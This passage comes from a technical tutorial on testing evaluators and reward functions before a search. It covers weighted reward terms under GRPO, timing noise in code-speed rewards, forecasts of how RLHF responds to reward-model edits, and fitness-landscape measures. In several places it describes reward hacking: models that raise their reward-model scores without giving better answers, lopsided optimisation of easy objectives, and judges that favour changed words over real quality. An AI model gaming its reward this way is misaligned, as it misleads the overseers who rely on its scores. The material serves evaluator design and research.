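For ten on-or-off parts, trying every combination takes fewer evaluations than the usual sampling method for Sobol indices and gives the indices exactly, apart from noise. Sampling makes more sense for settings with many possible values.

Interactions of this kind also occur in language models' answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward model, which is itself trained on people's preferences between answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, removed formatting from 18,537 answers and measured how far the reward model's score fell. Deleting headers and bold type lowered the score by 0.174 standard deviations and deleting list markers lowered it by 0.028, but deleting both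 lowered it by 0.485, which is 2.4 times the sum. List markers therefore look almost irrelevant if they are tested only with the headers in place. But part of the excess may come from the procedure, because the joint deletion also merged each list into a single paragraph.

### What an unchanged score can mean

Suppose the finished spelling program has a separate list of place names, and removing it leaves the score at 60. If the program never uses the list, the list is irrelevant and can be removed. If the general dictionary contains the same names, the list is redundant and can be removed as long as the dictionary stays. If the test contains no place names, the evaluator can't measure what the list does, and the test needs new items that include them.

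Two further tests separate them. In the first, the designer takes an output with correct place names, misspells them by hand and scores it again. If the score stays the same, the evaluator does not detect misspelled place names. If the score falls, the designer runs the second test, which is to remove the general dictionary and then compare the program with and without the list.

| Test | Irrelevant part | Redundant part | Blind evaluator |
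|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the list | No change | No change | No change |
| Misspell place names in the output | Score falls | Score falls | No change |
| Remove the list after removing its backup | No change | Score falls | No change |

If the designer doesn't know where the backup is, Morris sweeps can find it, since some of their starting settings will lack the backup. Either way, "no change" only means that any effect was too small for the test to detect. On a 100-word test, a list that helps with one word in 500 will usually appear to do nothing.

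### A reward with several terms

Many evaluators add up several terms, and the weights may be a poor guide to which term most affects the search. Suppose the spelling evaluator weights the share of words corrected at 0.7, running without a crash at 0.1 and brevity at 0.2. The first four candidates are edits of program B.

| Candidate | Words corrected | No crash | Brevity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
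| P | 0.23 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.441 |
| Q | 0.19 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.353 |
| R | 0.25 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.335 |
| S | 0.21 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.247 |

The ranking follows brevity exactly, and R, which corrects the most words, comes third. Removing the words-corrected term, which has 70% of the weight, doesn't change the ranking. Removing brevity changes it to R, P, S, Q. An empty program would get full marks for brevity and for not crashing, so it would score 0.3 and beat S.

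The reason is in the variance of a weighted sum, which *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) gives for two terms:

variance = w₁² × variance₁ + w₂² × variance₂ + 2w₁w₂ × covariance

Words corrected and brevity are uncorrelated in the example, so there is no covariance term. Words corrected contributes 0.49 × 0.0005 = 0.000245 to the variance and brevity contributes 0.04 × 0.1125 = 0.0045, so brevity accounts for 95% of it. The no-crash term contributes nothing at any weight because it is constant across the four candidates. The words-corrected term varies slightly, but it would need 30 times the weight of brevity before R ranked first.

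The no-crash term might still be worth keeping, since it would penalize a later candidate that crashes. Scoring a deliberately broken program shows whether the penalty is large enough.

Giving a troublesome reward term a tiny weight doesn't make it safe in GRPO, because GRPO rescales the scores within each group. If every answer in a group fails, their scores differ only in the brevity term, so that term determines the whole update, at full size, even with a weight of 0.001.

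Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, give a formula that works as a quick check. If σ is the standard deviation of a term within a group of answers, the term's effective weight is

effective weight = wσ / sum of wσ over all terms

In the example, this gives 19% to words corrected, 0% to not crashing and 81% to brevity. Jiang and colleagues train with these weights because they reason that a term with more variance carries a stronger signal. Their method ranks the answers in a group exactly as the plain weighted sum does and only makes the updates smaller, so it would also favour P.

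Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, varied the reward weights across training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The model earned one point for a correct answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect. Under GRPO, the share of overlong answers on AIME, a mathematics competition, changed by only 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points. It rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25. Keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, and in their runs with a smaller model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps while correctness fell.

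Normalizing each term separately before adding them gives the terms equal spread. GDPO does this, then normalizes the sum over the whole batch. It mostly did better than GRPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments. But in Jiang and colleagues' tests on a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy fell from 25.8% before training to 13.4% with GDPO, while the plain sum raised it to 39.0%. Normalizing the terms separately without the batch step gave 38.8%, so equal spread alone made hardly any difference in those tests.

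Liu and colleagues got better results from changing the form of the reward than from changing its weights. They gave the point for length only if the answer was also correct. With GDPO, this change raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training, but it also raised the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. With GRPO, it raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3%.

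### Multiplying gains or adding them

Some designers multiply the terms to stop one from making up for another. The geometric mean of n gains is the nth root of their product. Suppose the spelling program has to work in three languages, and each gain is the fraction of the way from the starting score to the ceiling.

| English | German | Finnish | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
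| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

As long as Finnish stays at its baseline, the geometric mean of the gains is zero, so a program that gains a lot in English and German scores the same as one that gains nothing. This happens even though each separate measure works. All the gains are zero at the start of a search, so a candidate has to improve every language at once to score above zero. Taking the geometric mean of the raw scores instead avoids this if every starting score is above zero.

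Another common repair is to put a small positive floor under each component. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which describes a system for ranking recommendations, uses one so that a single low score can't set the whole reward to zero. With a floor of 0.01, the first two rows of the table would score about 0.06 and 0.13. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026) uses a much lower floor, one billionth, in a score for comparing organizations. In a search, a floor that low would let a lucky gain of 0.001 in Finnish multiply the geometric mean by 100, so the search would mostly select for noise in Finnish.

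The arithmetic mean rises with every gain but doesn't reward balance. In the table, it ranks the program that has made no progress in Finnish above the one that has improved evenly. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules, calls the result "implicit sacrifice", in which the model maximizes an easy property at the expense of another. Sometimes no choice of weights will help. If the candidates have gains of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), a weighted average always ranks one of the lopsided candidates first, because the larger weight is at least 0.5 and the balanced candidate scores only 0.4. The geometric mean ranks the balanced candidate first.

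Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* that adding separate rewards for correctness and speed can work worse than rewarding only programs that are both correct and fast. They trained language models to solve programming-contest problems with fast code, and counted a program as fast if it ranked among the quickest 30% of human solutions. When a 7-billion-parameter model was rewarded only for programs that were both correct and fast, 46.2% of its programs were correct and 19.1% were both. When the two rewards were added, wrong programs could earn credit for speed, and the figures fell to 35.8% and 15.1%. Rewarding speed alone produced no correct programs. Adding the rewards did much less harm with a 32-billion-parameter model, lowering correctness from 70.2% to 68.3% and leaving the share of fast correct programs at about 31%.

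### Time limits and timing noise

A threshold determines which candidates an evaluator can tell apart. If the slowest tests of two programs take 3.0 and 3.6 seconds, only a time limit between those values separates the programs. A limit of 2 seconds fails both, and a limit of 5 seconds passes both.

Noise can close that gap, and Chambon and colleagues found that the kind of noise matters as much as the amount. They describe a measured time as

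measured time = true time × (1 + multiplicative noise) + additive noise

A busy processor that slows everything by 10% produces multiplicative noise. Fixed delays, such as the time it takes to dispatch a job, produce additive noise. A 50-millisecond delay is half the length of a 0.1-second test but less than 2% of the length of a 3-second test.

The simulation used pairs of programs in which one was on average 20% slower than the other. One set of problems had 35 tests per problem, typically taking 0.1 seconds each, and the other had 122, typically taking 2.7 seconds each. A timeout evaluator passed a program if its slowest test finished within the limit. A win-rate evaluator chose the program that was faster on more tests.

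Multiplicative noise made both evaluators gradually less accurate. On the short tests, additive noise of about 100 milliseconds reduced the timeout evaluator's accuracy to roughly 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, even though the researchers chose its limit with hindsight. The win rate's accuracy stayed well above chance because errors on individual tests partly cancel. On the long tests, both evaluators tolerated much more noise.

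The same thing happened with real models on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with short tests. Chambon and colleagues reduced the time limit from 10 seconds to 0.1 seconds for eight versions of the 7-billion-parameter model. All the scores fell, and at 0.1 seconds they lay between 29.6% and 30.6%. One version trained for speed got 30.2% and the version trained only for correctness got 30.6%, so the timeout didn't show that the first wrote faster code. A second measure on the same programs did. When the researchers compared the two versions' median correct programs on each problem, the speed-trained version was faster in 73.0% of the comparisons that weren't draws.

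A threshold sweep can therefore mislead if the designer looks only at whether scores move. In a wider comparison, moving from the loosest to the strictest setting in one family of time limits changed average scores by 35.1 points, but at any one setting the trained models differed by only 2.3 points on average. Ranking their programs against human solutions separated the models by 13.5 points.

The time limit in the reward also affected the results of training. When Chambon and colleagues trained for correctness on longer tests they had built for this purpose, 9.3% of programs were both correct and fast. Adding a 2-second limit raised that only to 10.6%, while a 0.5-second limit raised it to 17.5%, with correctness about the same in all three cases. Stricter limits, set for each test from the times of human solutions, reduced correctness. After 5,000 training steps with these limits, between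 31.0% and 35.5% of programs were correct, compared with 40.9% and 42.9% in two reference runs with other speed rewards.

A threshold can also work better than a graded score if the grading is mostly noise. When rewards counted speed only for correct programs, a pass mark for speed led to 17.8% of programs being both fast and correct, compared with 12.7% for a continuous speed score. Chambon and colleagues suspect that the pass mark filtered out some of the timing noise. Partial credit can rescue a search that starts at zero, but it may do harm when the noise is larger than the differences it rewards.

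They did much of this sweep before training anything. A simulator took stored human solutions of varying quality, applied each proposed reward to their recorded times, and checked whether better solutions got higher rewards. Rewards that rose more steadily with quality tended to have a larger share of fast, correct programs after training (rank correlation 0.79).

### Forecasting the effect of an edited reward

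An evaluator sweep shows how an edit changes the ranking of today's candidates. Wang and colleagues went a step further and forecast how a language model would change if training continued with an edited reward model. They sampled 16 answers to each of 200 prompts, scored every answer with the old and new reward models, and calculated

expected change in a feature ∝ average over prompts of Cov(feature, new score − old score)

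This is the selection term of the Price equation applied to the edit. If an edit meant to reward headers also raises the scores of long answers, the formula predicts that answers will get longer.

To test the formula, they edited the "price" of chosen features, their term for the average fall in score when a feature is deleted. Retraining a reward model can change its scores in unintended ways, so they also trained a placebo model on the same pairs of answers as the edited models. The placebo's labels were calculated from the original model's scores, which should leave every price unchanged. For the edited models, they shifted the labels only on pairs that differed in the chosen features.

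The four features were headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of resources. Each could have a higher or lower weight in the reward, which gives 16 combinations. The researchers used a balanced set of eight, called a fractional factorial design, and added the placebo to make nine reward models. They trained six starting models on each, for a total of 54 runs of 200 steps.

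The edits were smaller than intended. The researchers aimed to shift the reward for headers and list markers by about 1.85 standard deviations of the reward. On the starting models' own answers, the shift was 0.45 to 0.87 for headers and 0.20 to 0.49 for list markers. On answers from an earlier stage of training, the same edits had produced a shift of 0.73 to 0.99 for list markers. A designer should therefore measure an edit on answers from the model that will train against it.

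Two of the eight edits made answers grow until many hit the length limit, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis under a rule they had set beforehand. The other six edits and four features gave 24 forecasts. Twenty of these had the same sign for all six starting models, and all 20 were correct. The formula also accounted for 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length. A forecast based only on the change in how much each feature was rewarded accounted for 50%, mostly because it predicted length poorly, explaining 7% of the size of those changes compared with 84% for the covariance.

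The 82% is somewhat generous, because the researchers used the same runs to estimate how far a given covariance moves each feature. They then used those estimates, unchanged, to forecast what would happen when three better reward models replaced the original. All seven forecasts with a consistent sign were correct, and the formula explained 66% of the size of the changes.

Forecasting whether an edit would help was harder. Wang and colleagues measured the gap between the original reward model's score and the scores of two stronger judges, which widens when a model learns to score higher on the reward model without giving better answers. Over steps 20 to 30, the forecast ranked the six edits almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, though the order of the three replacement models did not reverse. These results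 come from one language model with 1.7 billion parameters, so forecasts may stay accurate for a different number of steps elsewhere.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the covariance changes as the model moves away from its starting point. In a later experiment, the researchers lowered the reward for formatting and recalculated the covariance after 400 steps. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model, but under a weaker penalty it had changed sign, so that the edited reward model favoured formatting more than the placebo did. They recommend recalculating the forecast at a checkpoint during training.

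## Mapping the scores around the starting point

A sweep tests changes that the designer has chosen. During a search, the changes come from the search's own mutation step, and each one builds on the last. A designer can imitate this without any selection by letting the mutation step wander away from the starting candidate and scoring every candidate along the way. This is called a random walk:

1. Take the candidate the search will start from and score it.
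2. Apply one mutation step, with the settings the search will use, and score the result.
3. Move to the new candidate even if its score is lower.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then return to the starting candidate and begin another walk.

Many short walks are better here than one long walk. Random edits usually damage a program, so a long walk tends to end up among broken programs that a real search would have discarded.

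### Four numbers from one walk

Suppose nine edits in a row, starting from spelling program B, give these ten scores:

20, 20, 23, 27, 27, 29, 26, 26, 22, 20

The lag-1 autocorrelation, ρ(1), measures how closely each score resembles the next:

ρ(1) = sum of (score − mean) × (next score − mean) / sum of (score − mean)²

The mean is 24, the numerator is 59 and the denominator is 104, so ρ(1) is 0.57. A value near 1 means that neighbouring candidates have similar scores, and a value near 0 means that the landscape is rugged. Ye and colleagues, who mapped the settings of nine software systems, treat 0.5 or more as smooth and 0.2 or less as highly rugged.

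The correlation length expresses the same thing in steps:

correlation length = −1 / ln ρ(1)

The correlation length here is 1.8 steps. This is the number of steps the autocorrelation takes to fall to 1/e, or about 0.37, if it shrinks by the same factor at every step. A one-step autocorrelation of 0.9 would give a correlation length of 9.5 steps.

Neutrality is the share of steps that change the score by no more than a tolerance ε. The nine changes are 0, 3, 4, 0, 2, −3, 0, −4 and −2. With ε = 0, three steps are neutral, and with ε = 2, five are. If the evaluator is noisy, ε has to be larger than the noise, because identical candidates will rarely get the same score.

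For information content, the designer writes each change as +, − or 0, which gives 0 + + 0 + − 0 − −, and looks at the eight pairs of consecutive symbols. If P is the share of pairs of a given kind,

information content = −sum of P × log₆ P, over the six kinds of pair whose symbols differ

The pair "0 +" occurs twice and four other unequal pairs occur once each, so the information content is 0.77. The maximum is 1, when all six kinds of unequal pair are equally common. A completely flat walk and a walk that rises at every step both get the minimum of 0, so information content needs to be read together with neutrality.

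Autocorrelation also needs to be read alongside other measures. In *Diagnosing Optimizer-Landscape Interaction via Representation in Subset Selection Multitasking*, Iman, Wei and Ahn (2026) encoded the choice of fingers for piano music in five ways while keeping the same scoring rule. All five landscapes had an autocorrelation above 0.90, and they differed mainly in neutrality.

Ten scores can illustrate the arithmetic but are too few to measure a landscape. For unrelated scores, the standard error of ρ(1) is about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten scores and 0.07 for 200. Independent noise also multiplies the autocorrelation by the reliability of the scores, so a true value of 0.9 would appear as 0.45 at a reliability of 0.5. Dividing the measured autocorrelation by the reliability corrects for this.

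### Turning a yes-or-no condition into a slope

People who generate software tests automatically have dealt with plateaus for decades. They search for inputs that make a program run every part of its code. Each condition the code checks creates two branches, one for each outcome. Suppose one branch runs only if x == 100, and the search starts at x = 37.

| x | 36 | 37 | 38 | 99 | 100 | 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
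| Branch runs (1 = yes) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Branch distance | 64 | 63 | 62 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the score only records whether the branch requiring x to equal 100 runs, 36 and 38 get the same score. Picking 32-bit integers at random would find 100 about once in 4.3 billion tries. Branch distance, which goes back to work by Bogdan Korel in 1990, measures how far the condition is from being true. Here it is |x − 100|, and lower is better. With this score, a search that adds or subtracts 1 can go from 37 to 100 in 63 steps, each an improvement. On a random walk of such steps near 37, neutrality, the share of steps that leave the score unchanged, falls from 100% under the original score to zero under branch distance.

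The plateau comes back if the program stores the result of a comparison before using it. For example, one line might set `ready = (x == 100)` and a later line check `if (ready)`. By then only "true" or "false" is left, so the distance from false to true is the same for every wrong x. Testers call this the flag problem. One remedy is to rewrite a copy of the program so that the later line compares x with 100 directly. The search uses the copy for its scores, and the tests it finds still work on the original.

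Designers can create the same problem in their own evaluators. If an evaluator computes an error of 0.03, compares it with a limit of 0.01 and returns only "fail", the optimizer can't use the error to rank failing candidates.

### Plateaus in 23 web services

In *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025) measured how common plateaus are in practice. They used EvoMaster, a tool that generates tests for web services and scores them by branch distance. They ran 30 random walks of 1,000 tests on each of 23 services and recorded every branch's score at every step. They also ran the tool's normal search 30 times to find which branches it could cover (run at least once). They left out the 2,008 branches that no run covered and analysed the remaining 7,029.

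They sorted the branches by whether the search and the random walk covered them in at least half of their runs:

| Covered in at least half of the runs by | Branches | Autocorrelation | Longest flat stretch (share of the walk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1,429 | 0.76 | 65% |
| Search only | 1,047 | 0.91 | 92% |
| Random walk only | 116 | 0.79 | 64% |
| Neither | 4,437 | 0.98 | 98% |

The hardest branches look the smoothest because neighbouring scores on a plateau are alike. The autocorrelation of a walk whose score never changes is undefined (0/0), but the study seems to have counted such walks as 1, since the average in the last row is 0.98.

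As expected, longer flat stretches went with lower success (rank correlation −0.58). More surprisingly, success rose with every measure of ruggedness. The ruggedness measures were probably mostly detecting the absence of a plateau, because when most walks are flat, a score that moves at all counts as rugged. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that rugged landscapes help a search. The correlations for all six measures were nearly the same size (0.58 to 0.61), which fits this explanation.

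Some of the relationship also comes from the method, because the same random walks supplied the landscape measures and helped to sort the branches into groups. A walk that covers a branch will usually have changed that branch's score along the way.

Sahin and colleagues attribute most of the plateaus to true-or-false flags and to null checks, which test whether a value is missing. Their counts suggest that null checks explain the uncovered branches better than flags do. Null checks made up 36% of the branches that no run covered, but only 20% of those that at least one run covered. Comparisons with zero, which compiled Java code usually uses to check flags, made up 51% and 61% respectively. Some of the uncovered null checks may be impossible to trigger through a web service, and no change to the score would help with those.

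Scores can also be flat because each test calls only part of a service, and a branch that the test doesn't reach scores zero regardless of the branch's condition. In one service with 168 branches, a single test affected between 7% and 54% of them. A more detailed branch distance can't help when the search isn't reaching the branch.

The overall figures also depend heavily on languagetool, which contains more than half of the 7,029 branches and had the flattest scores of all 23 services.

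The study was a replication of 2020 work by Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt on unit tests, which call pieces of code directly. They had also found higher autocorrelation on hard branches (0.90) than on easy ones (0.65). But a measure of the variety of flat and sloping stretches ranged from 0.87 to 0.96 in the original study and stayed below 0.05 in the replication. Sahin and colleagues rechecked their code and asked Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt for their raw data, but the one who replied no longer had it. Sahin and colleagues could not determine whether the difference came from the kind of testing or from an error in one of the studies.

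### Distance from the best candidate

A random walk shows whether scores change gradually, but not whether they lead anywhere. Jones and Forrest proposed a measure for that in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms* (1995):

fitness-distance correlation = Cov(score, distance to the best candidate) / (standard deviation of scores × standard deviation of distances)

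When higher scores are better, a fitness-distance correlation near −1 is ideal because scores rise steadily as candidates get closer to the best one. A common rule, used for example in *Hybrid Beamforming for RIS-Aided Communications* (2021), treats a value of 0.15 or more as misleading. The signs reverse for quantities such as running time, where lower is better.

The five spelling programs are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 edits from E. The correlation between these distances and the word-count scores of 12, 20, 35, 51 and 64 is −0.99.

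Jones and Forrest tested the measure on problems whose best solution was already known, but a designer who knew the best solution wouldn't need a search. The usual substitute is the best candidate found so far, as in *A Syntactic Adaptive Problem Solver Learning Landscape Structures for Scheduling* (2022). This can reverse the verdict. On ordinary text, programs A to D scored 95, 93, 90 and 88, while E, the best, scored 97. Suppose the designer has sampled only the first four:

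| Distance measured from | Correlation | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| E, the true best | +1.00 | Misleading |
| A, the best found so far | −1.00 | Ideal |

The scores do lead to A, but A is the wrong target. It is safer to use a reference candidate from outside the search instead. This candidate can show whether scores rise on the way to something good, even if it isn't the best possible one.

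### How often a step improves the score

Evolvability is the chance that a mutation step produces a better candidate. To measure it, the designer makes many separate edits of candidates with roughly the same score, and counts how many edits score higher. The results for the spelling programs might look like this:

| Starting score | Edits that improve it | Chance per edit | Edits per improvement |
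|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 of 200 | 8% | 12.5 |
| 35 | 8 of 200 | 4% | 25 |
| 51 | 2 of 200 | 1% | 100 |

The designer now knows that improvements will become about eight times rarer between 20 and 51, and can plan for it. If none of the 200 edits had improved the score, the chance of an edit improving it could still be as high as about 1.5%. When the scores are noisy, an edit that changes nothing will still beat its parent about half the time, so an improvement has to exceed the noise to count.

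In *Characterising Fitness Landscapes Through Evolvability*, Smith, Husbands and O'Shea recommend measuring each score level separately, because a single number for the whole landscape doesn't show the level at which a search will stall. On artificial landscapes where they could set the ruggedness and neutrality, their measures predicted how hard it was to find good solutions.

To measure evolvability at high scores, the designer needs high-scoring candidates. These can come from a short hill climb or from damaging copies of the reference candidate. The damaged copies may be unusually easy to improve, because undoing the damage is enough to raise their scores.

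A search can still make progress when most edits make a candidate worse. *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem* shows that for a genetic algorithm to beat random search, parents' scores must correlate with the upper tail of their offspring's scores. The average offspring can score poorly as long as the best offspring of high-scoring parents outscore the best offspring of low-scoring parents.

A search can still improve after reaching a point where evolvability is zero. Smith and colleagues describe an experiment in which Adrian Thompson evolved electronic circuits to recognize speech. At the start of one plateau, he tried every possible mutation and found none that raised the score. The population later improved, after neutral mutations had carried it to a different part of the plateau. This requires the search to accept candidates that score the same as their parents, so a hill climber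 that accepts only higher scores would have stopped.

### Where the measures go wrong

Multiplying every score by −1 would reverse the search's direction but leave autocorrelation, neutrality and information content unchanged, so these measures can't detect a deceptive landscape. In Lehman and Stanley's hard maze, a robot that stops slightly further along a dead end gets a slightly better score, so the landscape can look smooth there while leading away from the solution. Fitness-distance correlation does change sign, but the sign is meaningful only if the target used to measure distance is trustworthy.

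The correlation between score and distance to the target can fail even when the target is known. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) scores strings of zeros and ones by how rarely they switch between the two, so a string of all zeros gets the top score. Flipping every bit of a string leaves the number of switches unchanged but moves the string from d bits away from all zeros to n − d bits away, where n is its length. The two strings' contributions to the correlation cancel out, so the correlation over all strings is exactly zero.

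Even so, a genetic algorithm solved the problem easily by crossover, which joins the first part of one string to the last part of another. For example, 11110000 and 00001111 each have one switch, and crossing them in the middle gives 11111111, which has none. The algorithm had to sample only a billionth to a thousandth of all strings.

The prediction was wrong because the distance counted changed bits, while the algorithm moved by crossover. When Altenberg used a distance based on crossover, fitness-distance correlation predicted the result correctly. Evolvability, which doesn't use a distance, also predicted it correctly.

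The correlation can also make an easy search look hard. This happens when most candidates' scores rise with distance from the best candidate, but following the rise leads to the foot of a ridge that climbs to that candidate.

*A Note on Problem Difficulty Measures in Black-Box Optimization* (2007) proves a more general limit. Unless certain assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no measure, exact or approximate, can predict the difficulty of every problem in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. To see why this is plausible, suppose an evaluator gives 1 to any set of true-or-false values that satisfies a logical formula and 0 to the rest. The landscape has a peak if the formula has a solution and is flat if it doesn't, so a measure that always distinguished the two would show whether a solution exists.

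A designer only needs a measure that works for their own evaluator and mutation step, and they can test it on a smaller version of the task that the search can finish.

Sampling is a more common difficulty. Smith and colleagues mention a robot-control problem in which fewer than 0.0001% of random candidates scored above half the maximum, although a search reached that level fairly easily. A random sample there provides almost no information about the region where the search will spend most of its time. Ombaso, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *A Flexible and Generic Approach for Explainable Landscape Analysis*, offer a toolbox with five sampling methods and warn that these can make the same problem look different. One is an adaptive walk, which accepts only improving steps and so visits candidates more like those a search would keep.

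Missing candidates can also distort the measurement. When Huang and colleagues deleted half the candidates from their artificial landscapes, the measured autocorrelation fell from 0.115 to 0.055, a larger drop than noise caused. Smith and colleagues found that biased sampling did not change the predictions on their artificial landscapes, where candidates collected during hill climbing led to the same predictions as random ones.

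The size of the step also affects the autocorrelation. If single edits have an autocorrelation of 0.9 and it shrinks by the same factor with each further edit, a step of ten edits has an autocorrelation of only 0.35. Autocorrelations from two landscapes are therefore comparable only if the steps are of comparable size, and a designer who changes the mutation rate has to measure again.

### When a language model proposes the steps

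In many current searches, a language model rewrites the candidate, and no fixed rule determines which candidates are one step apart. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a candidate's neighbours as whatever the model generates from it. Changing the model or the prompt therefore changes the landscape. If the prompt also includes earlier candidates and their scores, the landscape changes as the search proceeds.

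In one study, evolutionary searches on six tasks revealed rugged landscapes with many separate peaks. On most of the heuristic-design tasks, about 80% of the algorithms fell in the best fifth of the score range. On a task of finding a formula for bacterial growth, 98% were far from the best. On a control task, most algorithms scored badly, a few scored very well, and hardly any fell in between, which suggests an isolated peak. The searches were already selecting by score, so these samples contain a larger share of good candidates than a random walk would.

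In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model repeatedly mutate small programs that steer an agent around a grid. They removed selection by accepting every valid result. They ran 150 chains of 300 mutations each, using 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs. In 71% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 100 different programs, and in 87% it produced fewer than 20 different structures. A conventional mutation operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, produced about 270 different programs and 143 structures per chain.

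The prompt's wording made a large difference. Over 30 repeats, asking for "exploratory modifications" gave an average of 269 programs with 140 structures, while asking for "a small mutation" gave 52 programs with 1.7 structures. Similar wordings could give very different results, so the designer has to test the actual prompt.

Among the seven model setups compared, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with one structure, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. The comparison used one chain per model and prompt, so the ranking is uncertain. The experiment also didn't score the programs, and programs with the same structure can behave differently.

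This repetition can distort the measures from a random walk. Some chains ended up alternating between two programs. If those two score 20 and 23, the autocorrelation is close to −1 and the landscape looks extremely rugged. If they score the same, it looks like a plateau. In both cases the walk has sampled only two candidates. The designer should first count the distinct candidates, which doesn't require running the evaluator.

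Prompts raise the same problem, because there is no obvious way to count the edits between two of them. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, converted prompts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured the distances between those. They then used a semivariogram, a tool from geology:

semivariance at distance d = ½ × average of (score − other score)², over pairs of prompts about d apart

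The curve normally rises with distance and levels off where the scores are no longer related. On two of the three tasks, translating descriptions into financial formulas and operating everyday apps, it levelled off at a short distance. On the third, labelling terms in financial documents, scores stayed related over about four times that distance. The method works on any collection of scored prompts and doesn't need a random walk. Extending the curve back to zero distance gives an estimate of the noise variance.

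Zhu and colleagues conclude that ruggedness alone doesn't predict which optimizer will work best, because different optimizers scored highest on the two rugged tasks. But the three optimizers they compared scored within two percentage points of each other on every task, with tests of 168 to 441 items. Differences that small could easily be noise, so the question is still open.

A model can also keep producing different candidates without ever changing the idea behind them. Ran, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *An Important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers*, looked for this in searches for molecules, fast graphics-processor programs and small sets of network nodes that represent the whole network. They labelled the best candidates by design, such as a molecule's central scaffold, and calculated an effective number of designs:

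effective number = exp(−sum of P × ln P)

where P is the share of candidates with each design. If 49 of 50 molecules share one scaffold and the last has another, the effective number is 1.1.

The researchers counted a run as strong evidence of collapse if its candidates used few designs, it had stopped improving with at least 30% of the budget left, and it was still well short of a known solution. Of 161 runs, 55% met all three conditions, and another 23% gave weaker evidence. The exact shares depend on cutoffs they chose for each task. Attempts to add variety, such as more randomness, several models or web search, gave limited and inconsistent benefits.

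One reason may be that the search compares a rough version of a new idea with a polished version of the old one. In the graphics-processor searches, ideas that scored poorly on the first attempt tended to get fewer attempts later. A designer can check for this beforehand by having the model write a first version of several ideas and measuring evolvability from each. The version with the lowest score may be the easiest to improve.

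## Testing whether higher scores mean what was intended

A landscape can be smooth, with well-spread scores and little noise, and still lead a search away from what the designer wants. To check the direction, the designer has to measure the target quality without using the evaluator:

1. Generate candidates the way the search will, at the same settings.
2. Score them with the evaluator.
3. Measure their quality in another way, such as an expert's reading or a much longer test.
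4. Compare score and quality across all the candidates, then among the highest scorers only.

The last comparison matters because the search will choose among high scorers. Suppose a language model rates eight spelling programs, and the programmer counts the words each one corrects and subtracts the words it spoils.

| Rating | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
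| Quality | 5 | 14 | 22 | 33 | 41 | 40 | 36 | 31 |

The correlation between the judge's ratings and quality is 0.80 over all eight programs but −0.97 among the top four. The judge gives higher ratings to programs that change more words, which raises quality up to a point and then lowers it. A search that keeps the top-rated program gets a quality of 31 when 41 was available.

Measuring quality usually takes the most effort, so it makes sense to focus on likely winners. A designer can generate 20 groups of 16 candidates, take the highest scorer from each group, and measure the quality of those 20 winners and 20 randomly chosen candidates. That takes 40 measurements instead of the 320 needed to measure every candidate. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winners' average quality should exceed that of the random candidates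 by about 1.77 times the correlation between score and quality, measured in standard deviations of quality. With 20 candidates on each side, the comparison will usually detect a correlation of 0.5 or more. Larger groups test the score under stronger selection.

The quality measure can be rough, because random errors in it weaken its correlation with the score without reversing it. But the measure must not share the evaluator's bias. If two language models both score long answers higher, their agreement is not evidence that long answers are better.

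### Verifiers that pass or fail

For a pass-or-fail verifier, the comparison comes down to two rates. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct answers that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Their difference is known as Youden's index:

J = TPR − FPR

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what J does in GRPO. A correct answer scores TPR on average and a wrong one scores FPR, so correct answers average J more. Subtracting the group mean from every score leaves that difference unchanged. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation σ, so

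advantage gap = J / σ

If a is the share of answers that are correct, the share that pass is q = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR, and σ = √(q(1 − q)). These formulas assume a very large group.

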